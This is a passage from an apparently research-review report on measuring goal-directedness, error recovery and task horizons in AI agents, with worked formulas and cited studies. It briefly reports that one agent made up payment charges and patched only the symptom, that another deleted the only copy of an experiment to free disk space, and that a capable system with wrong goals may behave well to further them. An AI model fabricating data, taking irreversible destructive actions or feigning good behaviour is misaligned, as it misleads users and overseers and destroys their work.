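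Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this an 80% chance, so its average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went the other way would too, because MEG doesn't distinguish between pursuing an outcome and avoiding it.

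MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simple programs in a small grid world. The aim was to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blew the program off course. When the researchers widened the goal from one square to four, the score of a program that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Many ways of behaving reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

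MEG has limits as a test of steering. It scores behavior in the situations a system normally meets, and the score can change when those situations do. It doesn't test whether the system would recover from disturbances, except those already part of the environment, like wind. The result also depends on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

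### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model might fail to reach a goal because it can't, or because it doesn't do all that it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

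The experiments used a simulated world containing three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. In the first of four main tasks, models measured the blocks and built the tallest two-block tower. In the second, they were given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The third required them to build those two towers while each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring.

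Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. They also tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and used 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well each model could have done on the whole task.

No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but instead built the wrong towers. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so longer text was not the main cause of the shortfall.

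Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the task with random interference, though neither completed it perfectly. These scores are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem, because they compare each model with its own abilities. Persistence in Nagel's sense depends on whether the tower gets built, and a model that is bad at building towers can still get a full score if it uses what ability it has.

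A separate test came closer to Nagel's idea. Models had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and they could then rebuild it or give up. The models more willing to rebuild mostly had higher goal-directedness scores, but the Gemini models, three of the eight tested, didn't fit this pattern.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the team left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to how persistent current agents are, though the method would work on them too.

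The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be making little effort, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related problem, arguing that success becomes a weaker sign of a system's real goals as the system becomes more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well to further them.

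### Four ways in which steering varies

Systems that steer toward an outcome can differ, first, in the size and variety of the disturbances they can overcome. The square-root program can recover from large changes to one variable but probably not from any change to its code. Flint points out that a self-driving car might recover if someone moved it to another street but not if someone altered critical parts of its computer's memory.

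Systems also vary in how many routes they can take to an outcome. A thermostat can handle an open window, a cold night or a crowd of guests, but only by turning the heating on or off. If the boiler breaks, it has no other response. A person in the same room could light a fire, put on a coat or call a plumber.

A system's target may be more or less constant. After a disturbance, the system might return to the same outcome, settle for a similar one or pursue a different one. Whether the target counts as constant depends on how we describe it. A tree that loses some branches will grow into a different shape, so it has kept its target if the target is "a full-grown tree" but not if it is one particular shape. If the description is vague enough, almost any target looks constant. A system can also hold its target firmly against disturbances and still be easy to redirect, as a thermostat is when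 someone turns the dial.

The last difference is how far ahead the target lies. A thermostat responds to the current temperature, a cat aims at where the mouse will be in a second or two, and builders work toward a house that won't exist for months. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system must be at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. In their example, a system that steers toward an outcome next week must also steer toward one tomorrow. That makes distant goals easier to detect, because signs of them should show up early. But a system that reliably reaches an outcome tomorrow may not be steering toward one next week.

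## What counts as recovering from an error

An agent that steers toward an outcome should get back on course after its own mistakes as well as after outside disturbances. Counting these recoveries takes some care, because a mistake can end without the agent noticing it, or seem to have ended while the damage remains.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build reliable computers worked out much of the vocabulary decades ago. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as what happens when a system stops delivering the service it should. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of the error. In the online shop, the fault was the agent's false belief about where the date code was, and the error was the wrongly edited file. The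 failure would have been another customer receiving an invoice with the day and month swapped.

This report uses "error" to mean the wrong step itself, as people who study AI agents often do. An agent recovers from an error when its own later steps remove the threat to its task. Recovery usually has three stages: the agent notices that something is wrong (*detection*), finds where it went wrong (*localization*), and undoes or bypasses the damage (*repair*).

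The standards body IEC includes detection in its definition of error recovery. That seems too strict, since an agent or an ordinary computer system can remove a threat it never detected. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes *masking*, in which a system has enough redundancy to cancel an error without explicitly detecting it. For example, three computers might do the same sum and use the majority answer.

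They also distinguish removing an error from dealing with the fault that caused it. A system can remove an error by going back to a saved state (*rollback*) or by moving to a new state that doesn't contain it (*rollforward*), but either way the fault may cause the same error again. The agent in the shop rolled back when it undid its first edit, but if it had kept its false belief, it might have edited the same file again.

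### One mistake and several ways to fail

Suppose a charity asks an agent to write to each of its 200 donors with the total they gave last year. The agent downloads the bank's records into a spreadsheet. At the fourth step, it puts the names in alphabetical order but doesn't move the amounts with them, so most donations now have the wrong name beside them.

The agent may never detect this. It sensibly checks the sum of the amounts against the bank's total, but shuffling the names can't change the sum. The totals match, and the agent writes 200 letters that look fine.

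Or it may notice at step 30 that a letter thanks a retired teacher for £40,000, when she gives £10 a month according to the charity's notes. It has detected the error but still has to localize it. If it blames the formula that adds up each donor's gifts, it will rewrite a formula that was correct. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest action that the agent never undid and before which the task was still solvable. In this example, the root cause is the sorting at step 4. A root cause is harder to find when it is many steps back, so *ParaRecover* (2026), a test for agents that use tools, classes errors from the previous round as easier than errors that have spread over several rounds.

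If the agent does trace the problem to step 4, it still has to repair the damage. Alphabetizing destroyed the original order of the names, so the agent needs to download the records again. If it has lost access to the bank's website, it can't fix the error even though it has found it.

The agent has recovered from the error only when both the spreadsheet and the letters waiting in the outbox are correct.

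### Deciding when an error is over

Anyone can open the charity's letters and check them, but researchers who study hundreds of runs need a rule for deciding when an agent has recovered. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. For each error, they specified what observable evidence would show that it no longer blocked the task, and they dated recovery to the first step where that evidence appeared. They counted failed repair attempts as part of the same error, so an agent that fixes a problem on its fourth try has recovered from one error out of one. If the agent recovers and then repeats the mistake, that counts as a new error.

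A screen can look the same as before even though a hidden settings file has changed, as Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery*. They count an agent as back in an earlier state only if the same later actions would have the same results. To test this, they take a successful run, disrupt it partway through, and let the agent try to get back to where it was. Then they replay the rest of the original run from wherever the agent ends up and see whether the task still succeeds. They also check that the screen matches.

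This is a good test of whether an agent has undone a mistake, but it is too strict as a general test of recovery. An agent that fixed the invoices in a different way, in a state that the original run never visited, might fail it. Duan and colleagues accept a valid alternative path, and anyone interested in whether agents steer toward outcomes should too, since taking another route to the same target is part of steering toward it.

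### Cases that resemble recovery

The simplest response to a failed action is to repeat it. If a page didn't load because the network briefly dropped out, clicking again will work, but the agent hadn't made an error. If the agent mistyped a file name, it may type the name correctly next time just because a model's output varies. That should count as recovery, because the agent's own later step removed the threat, but it is the least impressive kind. An agent that can only repeat itself is like the thermostat that can only turn the heating on, and it will keep trying even when the action can't work.

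Lucky recoveries are harder to classify. Suppose the charity's agent notices that December is missing and downloads the records again, replacing the scrambled spreadsheet without knowing it was scrambled. Avižienis and colleagues note that errors in computers can disappear in a similar way, when new data overwrites them. This should count toward a recovery rate, since the letters come out right, but it is hardly evidence that the agent was steering toward correct letters. Researchers could test whether the fix was luck by giving the agent the same scrambled spreadsheet twenty times, with all twelve months present. If it fixed the problem in eighteen of those runs, luck would be a poor explanation.

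Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between the pages of two products, although it already knows that one is over budget and the other meets every requirement. Eventually it picks the right one and moves on without mentioning the loop. They count this as recovery, and found no visible sign that the agent had recognized the problem in 172 of their 725 recoveries. Counting such cases seems right, because the agent got out of the loop by continuing with its task, which is what steering toward an outcome would look like from outside. If a loop ends only because the scaffold runs out of steps, the run has failed. A model may also recognize a problem without writing that it has.

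Some scaffolds save copies of the agent's files and restore the last good one when a test fails. Because an agent includes its scaffold, this is self-recovery in one sense, but the model did nothing to cause it and might have been stuck in a different scaffold. It is best to count such recoveries separately unless the model asked for the rollback. Researchers differ on what to attribute to the agent. Duan and colleagues include an agent's built-in retries in self-recovery, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, assigns retry and recovery logic to the scaffold and uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting.

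An agent may also fix the error it can see and leave the cause alone, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching". In one of their examples, an agent auditing someone's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. The invented figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft of a post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, so this shouldn't count as recovery. When an error had spread to another application, agents without hints failed in 67% of runs to go back to the application where it began.

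Not every workaround is a symptom patch, however. Engineers often use a workaround to isolate a fault and fix the fault later, and an agent may sensibly leave the cause of an error in place once it can't affect anything the user asked for. If the charity's agent abandons the scrambled spreadsheet and takes the totals directly from the bank, it has recovered, even though the spreadsheet is still wrong.

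If the agent reports that it can't restore the records and stops, it has detected the error but hasn't recovered from it, because the charity still has no letters to send. Stopping is still much better than sending the wrong letters. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures that a system signals from failures that it doesn't, and studies of agents should make the same distinction.

Finally, an agent that gets past an obstacle it didn't create, such as a website that is down, shows what engineers call *robustness* rather than recovery from an error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) presents a test built from agents' own mistakes and contrasts it with an earlier one based on disturbances in the environment. Outside faults and the agent's own errors can be hard to separate in a real run. If the agent sees an error page and concludes that the charity has no donors, an outside fault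 has led to an error by the agent. Soares's argument covers both kinds of setback, so evidence about robustness is still relevant to it.

### Correcting an answer

Some of the best-known research on whether AI can fix its own mistakes studies *self-correction*, in which a model revises its own answer or reasoning, rather than agents. Typically, a model answers a math question and then reviews its answer. It has no damage to undo, but it often has no failed test or error message to show that the first answer was wrong. An agent's errors may be harder to repair, but the agent more often gets signals like these that help it notice them.

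In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from having models revise their answers, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems rose to 97.5%, because it never had to revise an answer that was already right. When they didn't use the correct answers, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their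 own reasoning was correct.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) treats self-correction as a matter of two rates. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right at first, then fixes a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share g of the right ones. Its accuracy after the review is:

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c

If p is 95%, c is 20% and g is 5%, accuracy falls to 91.25%. The model fixes a fifth of its errors but spoils more answers than it fixes, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. With those values of p and g, it would have to fix 95% of its errors to break even. An agent can also do harm by "repairing" a step that was right, so a high recovery rate doesn't guarantee that its revisions help overall.

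### What reasoning models changed

Companies have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that goes wrong and then corrects itself gets the same reward as one that was right from the start. Examples written by people rarely include such mistakes and corrections, since people prefer to show polished work.

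Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much this matters. Tsui placed the same error, in the simplest cases something like "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. Tsui calls the gap a "blind spot":

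blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer ÷ accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but 28% of the time when it was in its own answer, would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually make the correction when prompted.

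Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text. Tsui traced the difference to training examples. The typical example used to train ordinary chat models contained no words like "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contained dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model reduced its blind spot by 76%. This is good evidence that models learn to correct themselves from seeing mistakes corrected. There is less direct evidence that reinforcement learning produces the habit in the first place, which Tsui inferred from how often models trained that way correct themselves.

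The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss errors in normal use, because the models hadn't made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could have caught those errors the first time, but may not have known enough to catch the rest.

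In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still wrote that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without something external to check it against. This is compatible with Tsui's results, because reasoning models catch many mistakes while they are working, whereas Huang and colleagues had models review finished answers. The errors left in a reasoning model's finished answer are presumably ones its own checking already missed.

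### Why a better model may repair a smaller share

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a set of school math questions, then asked them to check the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and fixed 17% of its errors (5 of 30). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and fixed 27% of its errors (45 of 168), and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and fixed 29%. The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox".

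Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. About 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which are easy to catch on a second look. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly about it, and a model that misunderstood a problem once will probably misunderstand it again.

A small example shows how this can happen even if the stronger model is better at repairing every kind of error. Suppose two models attempt the same large set of tasks:

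| | Easy errors repaired | Hard errors repaired | All errors repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 58 |
| Stronger model | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 13 |

The stronger model has the lower overall recovery rate because it rarely makes the easy errors that would have raised its average. If the weaker model had to repair the stronger model's 20 errors, we would expect it to fix about four of them, compared with the stronger model's seven.

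Li's evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek-Chat level with GPT-3.5, and the models classified their own errors, possibly without understanding them. They could also fix errors they didn't recognize. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, yet it fixed 29% when asked to check them, perhaps because it sometimes solved the problem again from scratch. And since Li tested only wrong solutions, we don't know how many correct ones the same request would have made wrong.

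Hu and colleagues found a possible case of a stronger agent recovering less often. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of their tasks from a fresh start and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68.9%, but when each agent took over its own failed runs partway through, GPT 5.5 recovered slightly less often (21.7% against 23.7%). They attribute this to GPT 5.5's remaining errors being harder. The gap is small enough to be chance, and across the six agents they tested, the better ones generally recovered more often. Still, harder errors could make a stronger agent look worse at recovering, so a fair comparison has to give both agents the same errors.

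## How error rates and repair rates combine to set a horizon

We can't tell from an agent's recovery rate alone how long a task it can finish. An agent that repairs half of its errors may do very well with one error every thousand steps but very badly with one every ten. We'll start with a model of how the two rates combine that is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The simplest model

Suppose that at each step an agent has a chance ε of making an error that will ruin the task unless the agent repairs it, and that it repairs a share r of these errors in time. The chance that a step brings a fatal error is then ε(1 − r). To finish a task of n steps, the agent has to avoid this n times in a row:

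success = (1 − ε(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (ε = 0.01) and never repairs any, its chance of getting through 69 steps is 0.99^69, or almost exactly one half, so its 50% horizon is 69 steps. If it repairs nine errors out of ten (r = 0.9), the chance of a fatal error per step drops to 0.1% and the horizon rises to 693 steps. In general, the horizon is about 0.693 divided by ε(1 − r), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

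The agent's developers could double the horizon again, to about 1,386 steps, either by halving ε to 0.5% or by raising r from 90% to 95%. Both changes halve the number of fatal errors, since the second halves the share of errors left unrepaired. Raising r from 0% to 50%, or from 98% to 99%, would double the horizon for the same reason. If ε stayed the same, an agent that repaired 90% of its errors would have to repair 99.9% of them to finish tasks a hundred times as long.

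Very different agents can have the same horizon:

| Chance of an error per step | Share repaired | 50% horizon | Average errors in a successful 693-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 693 steps | 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 693 steps | about 6 |
| 10% | 99% | 693 steps | about 69 |

METR would get the same curve from all three agents, because the formula depends on ε and r only through the product ε(1 − r).

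The model assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which people had labeled every step as correct or incorrect. One wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. We can keep the formula if we count a cluster of wrong steps as one error, so that ε is the chance that a new cluster begins and r is the share of clusters the agent recovers from. If we counted each wrong step separately, we would greatly overestimate ε.

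### What a repair rate is made of

An error usually stays repairable for a while. Suppose that at each step an outstanding error has a chance ρ of being repaired and a chance δ of becoming permanent, and otherwise stays as it is. Whatever happened before, the agent is always in the same position at the next step, so the chance of an eventual repair satisfies

r = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)r

which gives

r = ρ/(ρ + δ)

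With ρ at 9% and δ at 1%, the agent repairs 90% of its errors, and an error lasts ten steps on average. With ρ at 0.9% and δ at 0.1%, the agent still repairs 90%, but an error lasts a hundred steps on average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed model of this kind to agents' runs. In this model, a run moves among several intermediate states until it reaches success or fatal failure, the two states it can't leave.

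An agent can therefore raise its repair rate without getting better at fixing errors, by working in an environment where it can undo more of its actions. Keeping ρ at 9% and cutting δ from 1% to about 0.5% raises r to roughly 95%, which doubles the horizon. Saved copies of files have this effect for a programming agent, but they don't help with an email it has already sent.

Restoring a saved copy is also often not enough to recover from an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Claude judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. There are also some effects that the scaffold can't undo. In one run, an agent renamed the account it was using in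 a company's chat system, and resetting the agent would not have changed the name back.

δ covers only damage that ruins the task, which is narrower than damage that nobody can undo. In a run described by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared a large folder that held the only copy of a long experiment. The experiment was lost for good, but the run still passed its test, so in this model the agent did nothing wrong.

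Early detection matters because damage can become permanent while the agent is unaware of it. Suppose the agent with ρ at 9% and δ at 1% takes 20 steps to notice each error and can't start repairing it until then. The chance that an error is still repairable after those 20 steps is 0.99^20, or 82%, and the agent then repairs 90% of the errors that are. Its overall repair rate falls from 90% to 74%, and its horizon from 693 steps to about 262. This calculation probably understates the harm of late detection, since δ should rise as more work comes to depend on the error. Wang and colleagues found that in their failed runs, the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

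### The cost of repairs

Repairs also take steps. Duan and colleagues found that when agents noticed an error, they usually did so about one step after making it, but the time they took to fix it varied widely. Some recoveries took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on websites.

Suppose a repair takes c steps on average, and the agent is as likely to make errors during repairs as at any other time. A task with n steps of useful work then takes n/(1 − εc) steps in total. At an error rate of 1% and ten steps per repair, 693 steps of work take about 770. If the error rate is 10% instead, εc is 1, so the agent makes an average of one new error during each repair and may never finish. The simple formula gave this agent the same horizon as the other two in the table because it leaves out the steps spent on repairs.

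If no error is ever permanent, then δ is zero, r is 1, and the formula gives certain success at any length. Only the agent's budget of steps, computing power or money can stop it. An agent with a 1% error rate, ten-step repairs and a limit of 1,000 steps can do about 900 steps of useful work. It will usually finish an 800-step task, but it can finish a 1,000-step task only by making no errors, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. The success rate of the agent with permanent errors and a 693-step horizon falls much more gradually, from 45% at 800 steps to 37% at 1,000.

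Real agents seem to have both problems. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark that builds long tasks by combining skills, scored the same runs at a smaller and a larger budget. Among runs that hit a failure within the smaller budget, the larger one raised task success from 13.6% to 70.8% on workloads in the 64K band, but only from 5.3% to 27.4% in the 1M band. Agents also became worse at recovering as the workload grew. When they had up to seven further checks to fix a failed goal, they fixed it 87.9% of the time at 64K and 73.0% at 1M. The unrepaired share more than doubled, which would cut an agent's horizon by more than half if its error rate stayed the same. The simple model is therefore wrong to assume that r is fixed for a given agent.

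A bigger budget also can't fix an error that nobody detects. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a model proposes a result for each step, a check accepts or rejects it, and the model gets up to R tries. If the check rejects a share q of results, and a share a of the accepted ones are wrong, the chance of getting through a step correctly is

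(1 − q^R)(1 − a)

Suppose the check rejects half of all results and 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. Over 100 steps, the model succeeds 1.5% of the time with five tries per step and 33% with ten. Even with unlimited tries, it succeeds only 37% of the time, because extra tries don't fix wrong results that the check accepts.

### Half-lives

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an agent fails fatally in the next unit of task length, given that it has survived so far. In the simplest model it is ε(1 − r) at every step, which makes the agent's survival resemble that of a radioactive atom. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit this pattern, with length measured in human minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of h would succeed on a task of length t with probability

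success = 2^(−t/h)

so that its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also gives horizons for higher standards of reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

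When Ord wrote, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The half-life model predicts a third, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were. Judged by eye, the half-life curve fit the results of six agents about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

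Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents were therefore "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. All three agents in the table above have a constant hazard rate, including the one that repairs 99% of its errors. A constant hazard rate means that fatal errors are as likely late in a task as early, but it doesn't measure how many other errors the agent fixed, since an agent that breaks something and repairs it has still got that subtask right.

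The version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* on the website of the research group Forethought includes a point that still holds despite this objection. If an agent's hazard rate falls by the same factor at every stage of a task, all its horizons grow by that factor, and no other change makes them all grow equally. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at nearly the same pace, so newer agents seem to have lower hazard rates at every stage of a task. But the product ε(1 − r) halves whether agents make half as many errors or leave half as many unrepaired.

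### Hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested the half-life model by fitting METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall length of task that the agent can manage, and k sets how its hazard changes along the way. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's model again. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car that is wearing out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour has a better chance of surviving the next.

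Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord accepted the result and abandoned the constant hazard rate. The values for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, while the value for the humans who attempted METR's tasks was about 0.37. With k at 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the task doubles in length. Three agents with the same one-hour horizon would then do very differently on other tasks:

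| k | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 74% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

A lower k is an advantage on tasks longer than the horizon and a disadvantage on shorter ones. Ord noted that k had barely changed as models improved, and that nearly all the progress had come from changes in λ, which lower the hazard at every stage. Claude Opus 4.5 was puzzling because it had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. Ord had expected it to have a humanlike k, but Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other AI agents.

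METR's curve fit slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two agree near the middle but differ greatly at the ends, and the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits METR's curve to results on math problems, but treats it as a convenient summary rather than a description of how a model's reasoning fails.

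### Does falling hazard show recovery?

Hamilton's result could be a sign of recovery. An agent might learn how the code works from its early mistakes and then repair later ones more easily. Humans, who presumably do this better, have a lower k. Ord had already suggested in 2025 that humans' slower decline on long tasks might come from fixing earlier failures.

METR never measures hazard partway through a task. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, which agents attempt from beginning to end. To read the curve as one task unfolding, we have to assume that four-hour tasks are like one-hour tasks, only longer.

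Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at half of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. If the hazard were the same on every task, a 45% success rate at one hour would imply only about 4% at four hours. The hazard therefore seems to fall steeply, even though it is constant within each task. Ord warned of this in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and pointed out that mixing people of different ability could have the same effect on the human curve.

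In the most extreme mix, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. If the share it can solve shrinks in the right way as tasks get longer, the results will match METR's curve exactly, even though chance plays no part in whether a run succeeds. GPT-5 was partway to this extreme. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If every run on these tasks had been a coin flip, all six of the runs METR normally does per task would have succeeded on only one task in 64.

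GPT-5 isn't unusual in this. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the combinations of task and AI system in METR's data, all the runs had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if only a task's length mattered and the runs were otherwise independent. Whether an agent succeeds seems to depend heavily on which task it gets. This doesn't rule out recovery, since an agent might solve a task every time because it never goes wrong there or because it always repairs the damage, and we can't tell which from the shape of METR's curve.

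Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a mix of tasks with constant hazard can produce the curve exactly whenever METR's steepness parameter β is 1 or less. β is in this range if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for the agents that Kwa and colleagues studied. Zhao also shows that tasks with hazard that rises from beginning to end can produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. A value of k below 1 in Hamilton's analysis therefore puts no upper limit on how fast hazard rises within a task.

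### What repeated runs add

Running an agent more than once on each task does help. If hazard is constant within tasks, surviving two one-hour runs of the same task is as hard as surviving one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. So the chance that two runs on a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run on a two-hour task succeeds, even when we average over tasks of differing difficulty. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than that, the hazard within tasks must be rising, at least if long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. In Zhao's model, the general rule is

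chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

where k now describes hazard within a task. The more often runs of the same task agree with one another, the larger k will be.

Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. Some results suggested that it rises. On METR's original tasks, all five leading models had estimates of k clearly above 1 when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. On the newer tasks, three of the five did, and none did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper that independently found values of k above 1 in METR's data.

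Even this doesn't show that agents get into more trouble as they go along, because it assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind with chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer fed into the next calculation. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, did each chain eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains twice as long, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

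Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder. These weren't agent tasks and involved no files or tools. But a large programming project also gives an agent more material from the start, so the same thing could easily happen there. If it does, success will fall faster with task length than the hazard within a task would predict, and k will come out too high. Zhao proves that pass-or-fail results usually can't reveal this problem, however many runs there are. The remedy is to use tasks designed to begin identically and record at fixed points whether each run is still on course.

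Even if we knew exactly how hazard changes within a task, and so whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on, we still wouldn't know their repair rate. An agent that never repairs its errors and one that always repairs 99% of them can both have flat hazard. Rising hazard might mean that the agent is making more errors or that it is fixing fewer of them.

### Human minutes and agent steps

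The simple model counts an agent's steps, while METR's curves, and the hazard rates that Ord and Hamilton derived from them, use the number of minutes a human would need for the task. Steps don't convert to human minutes at a fixed rate.

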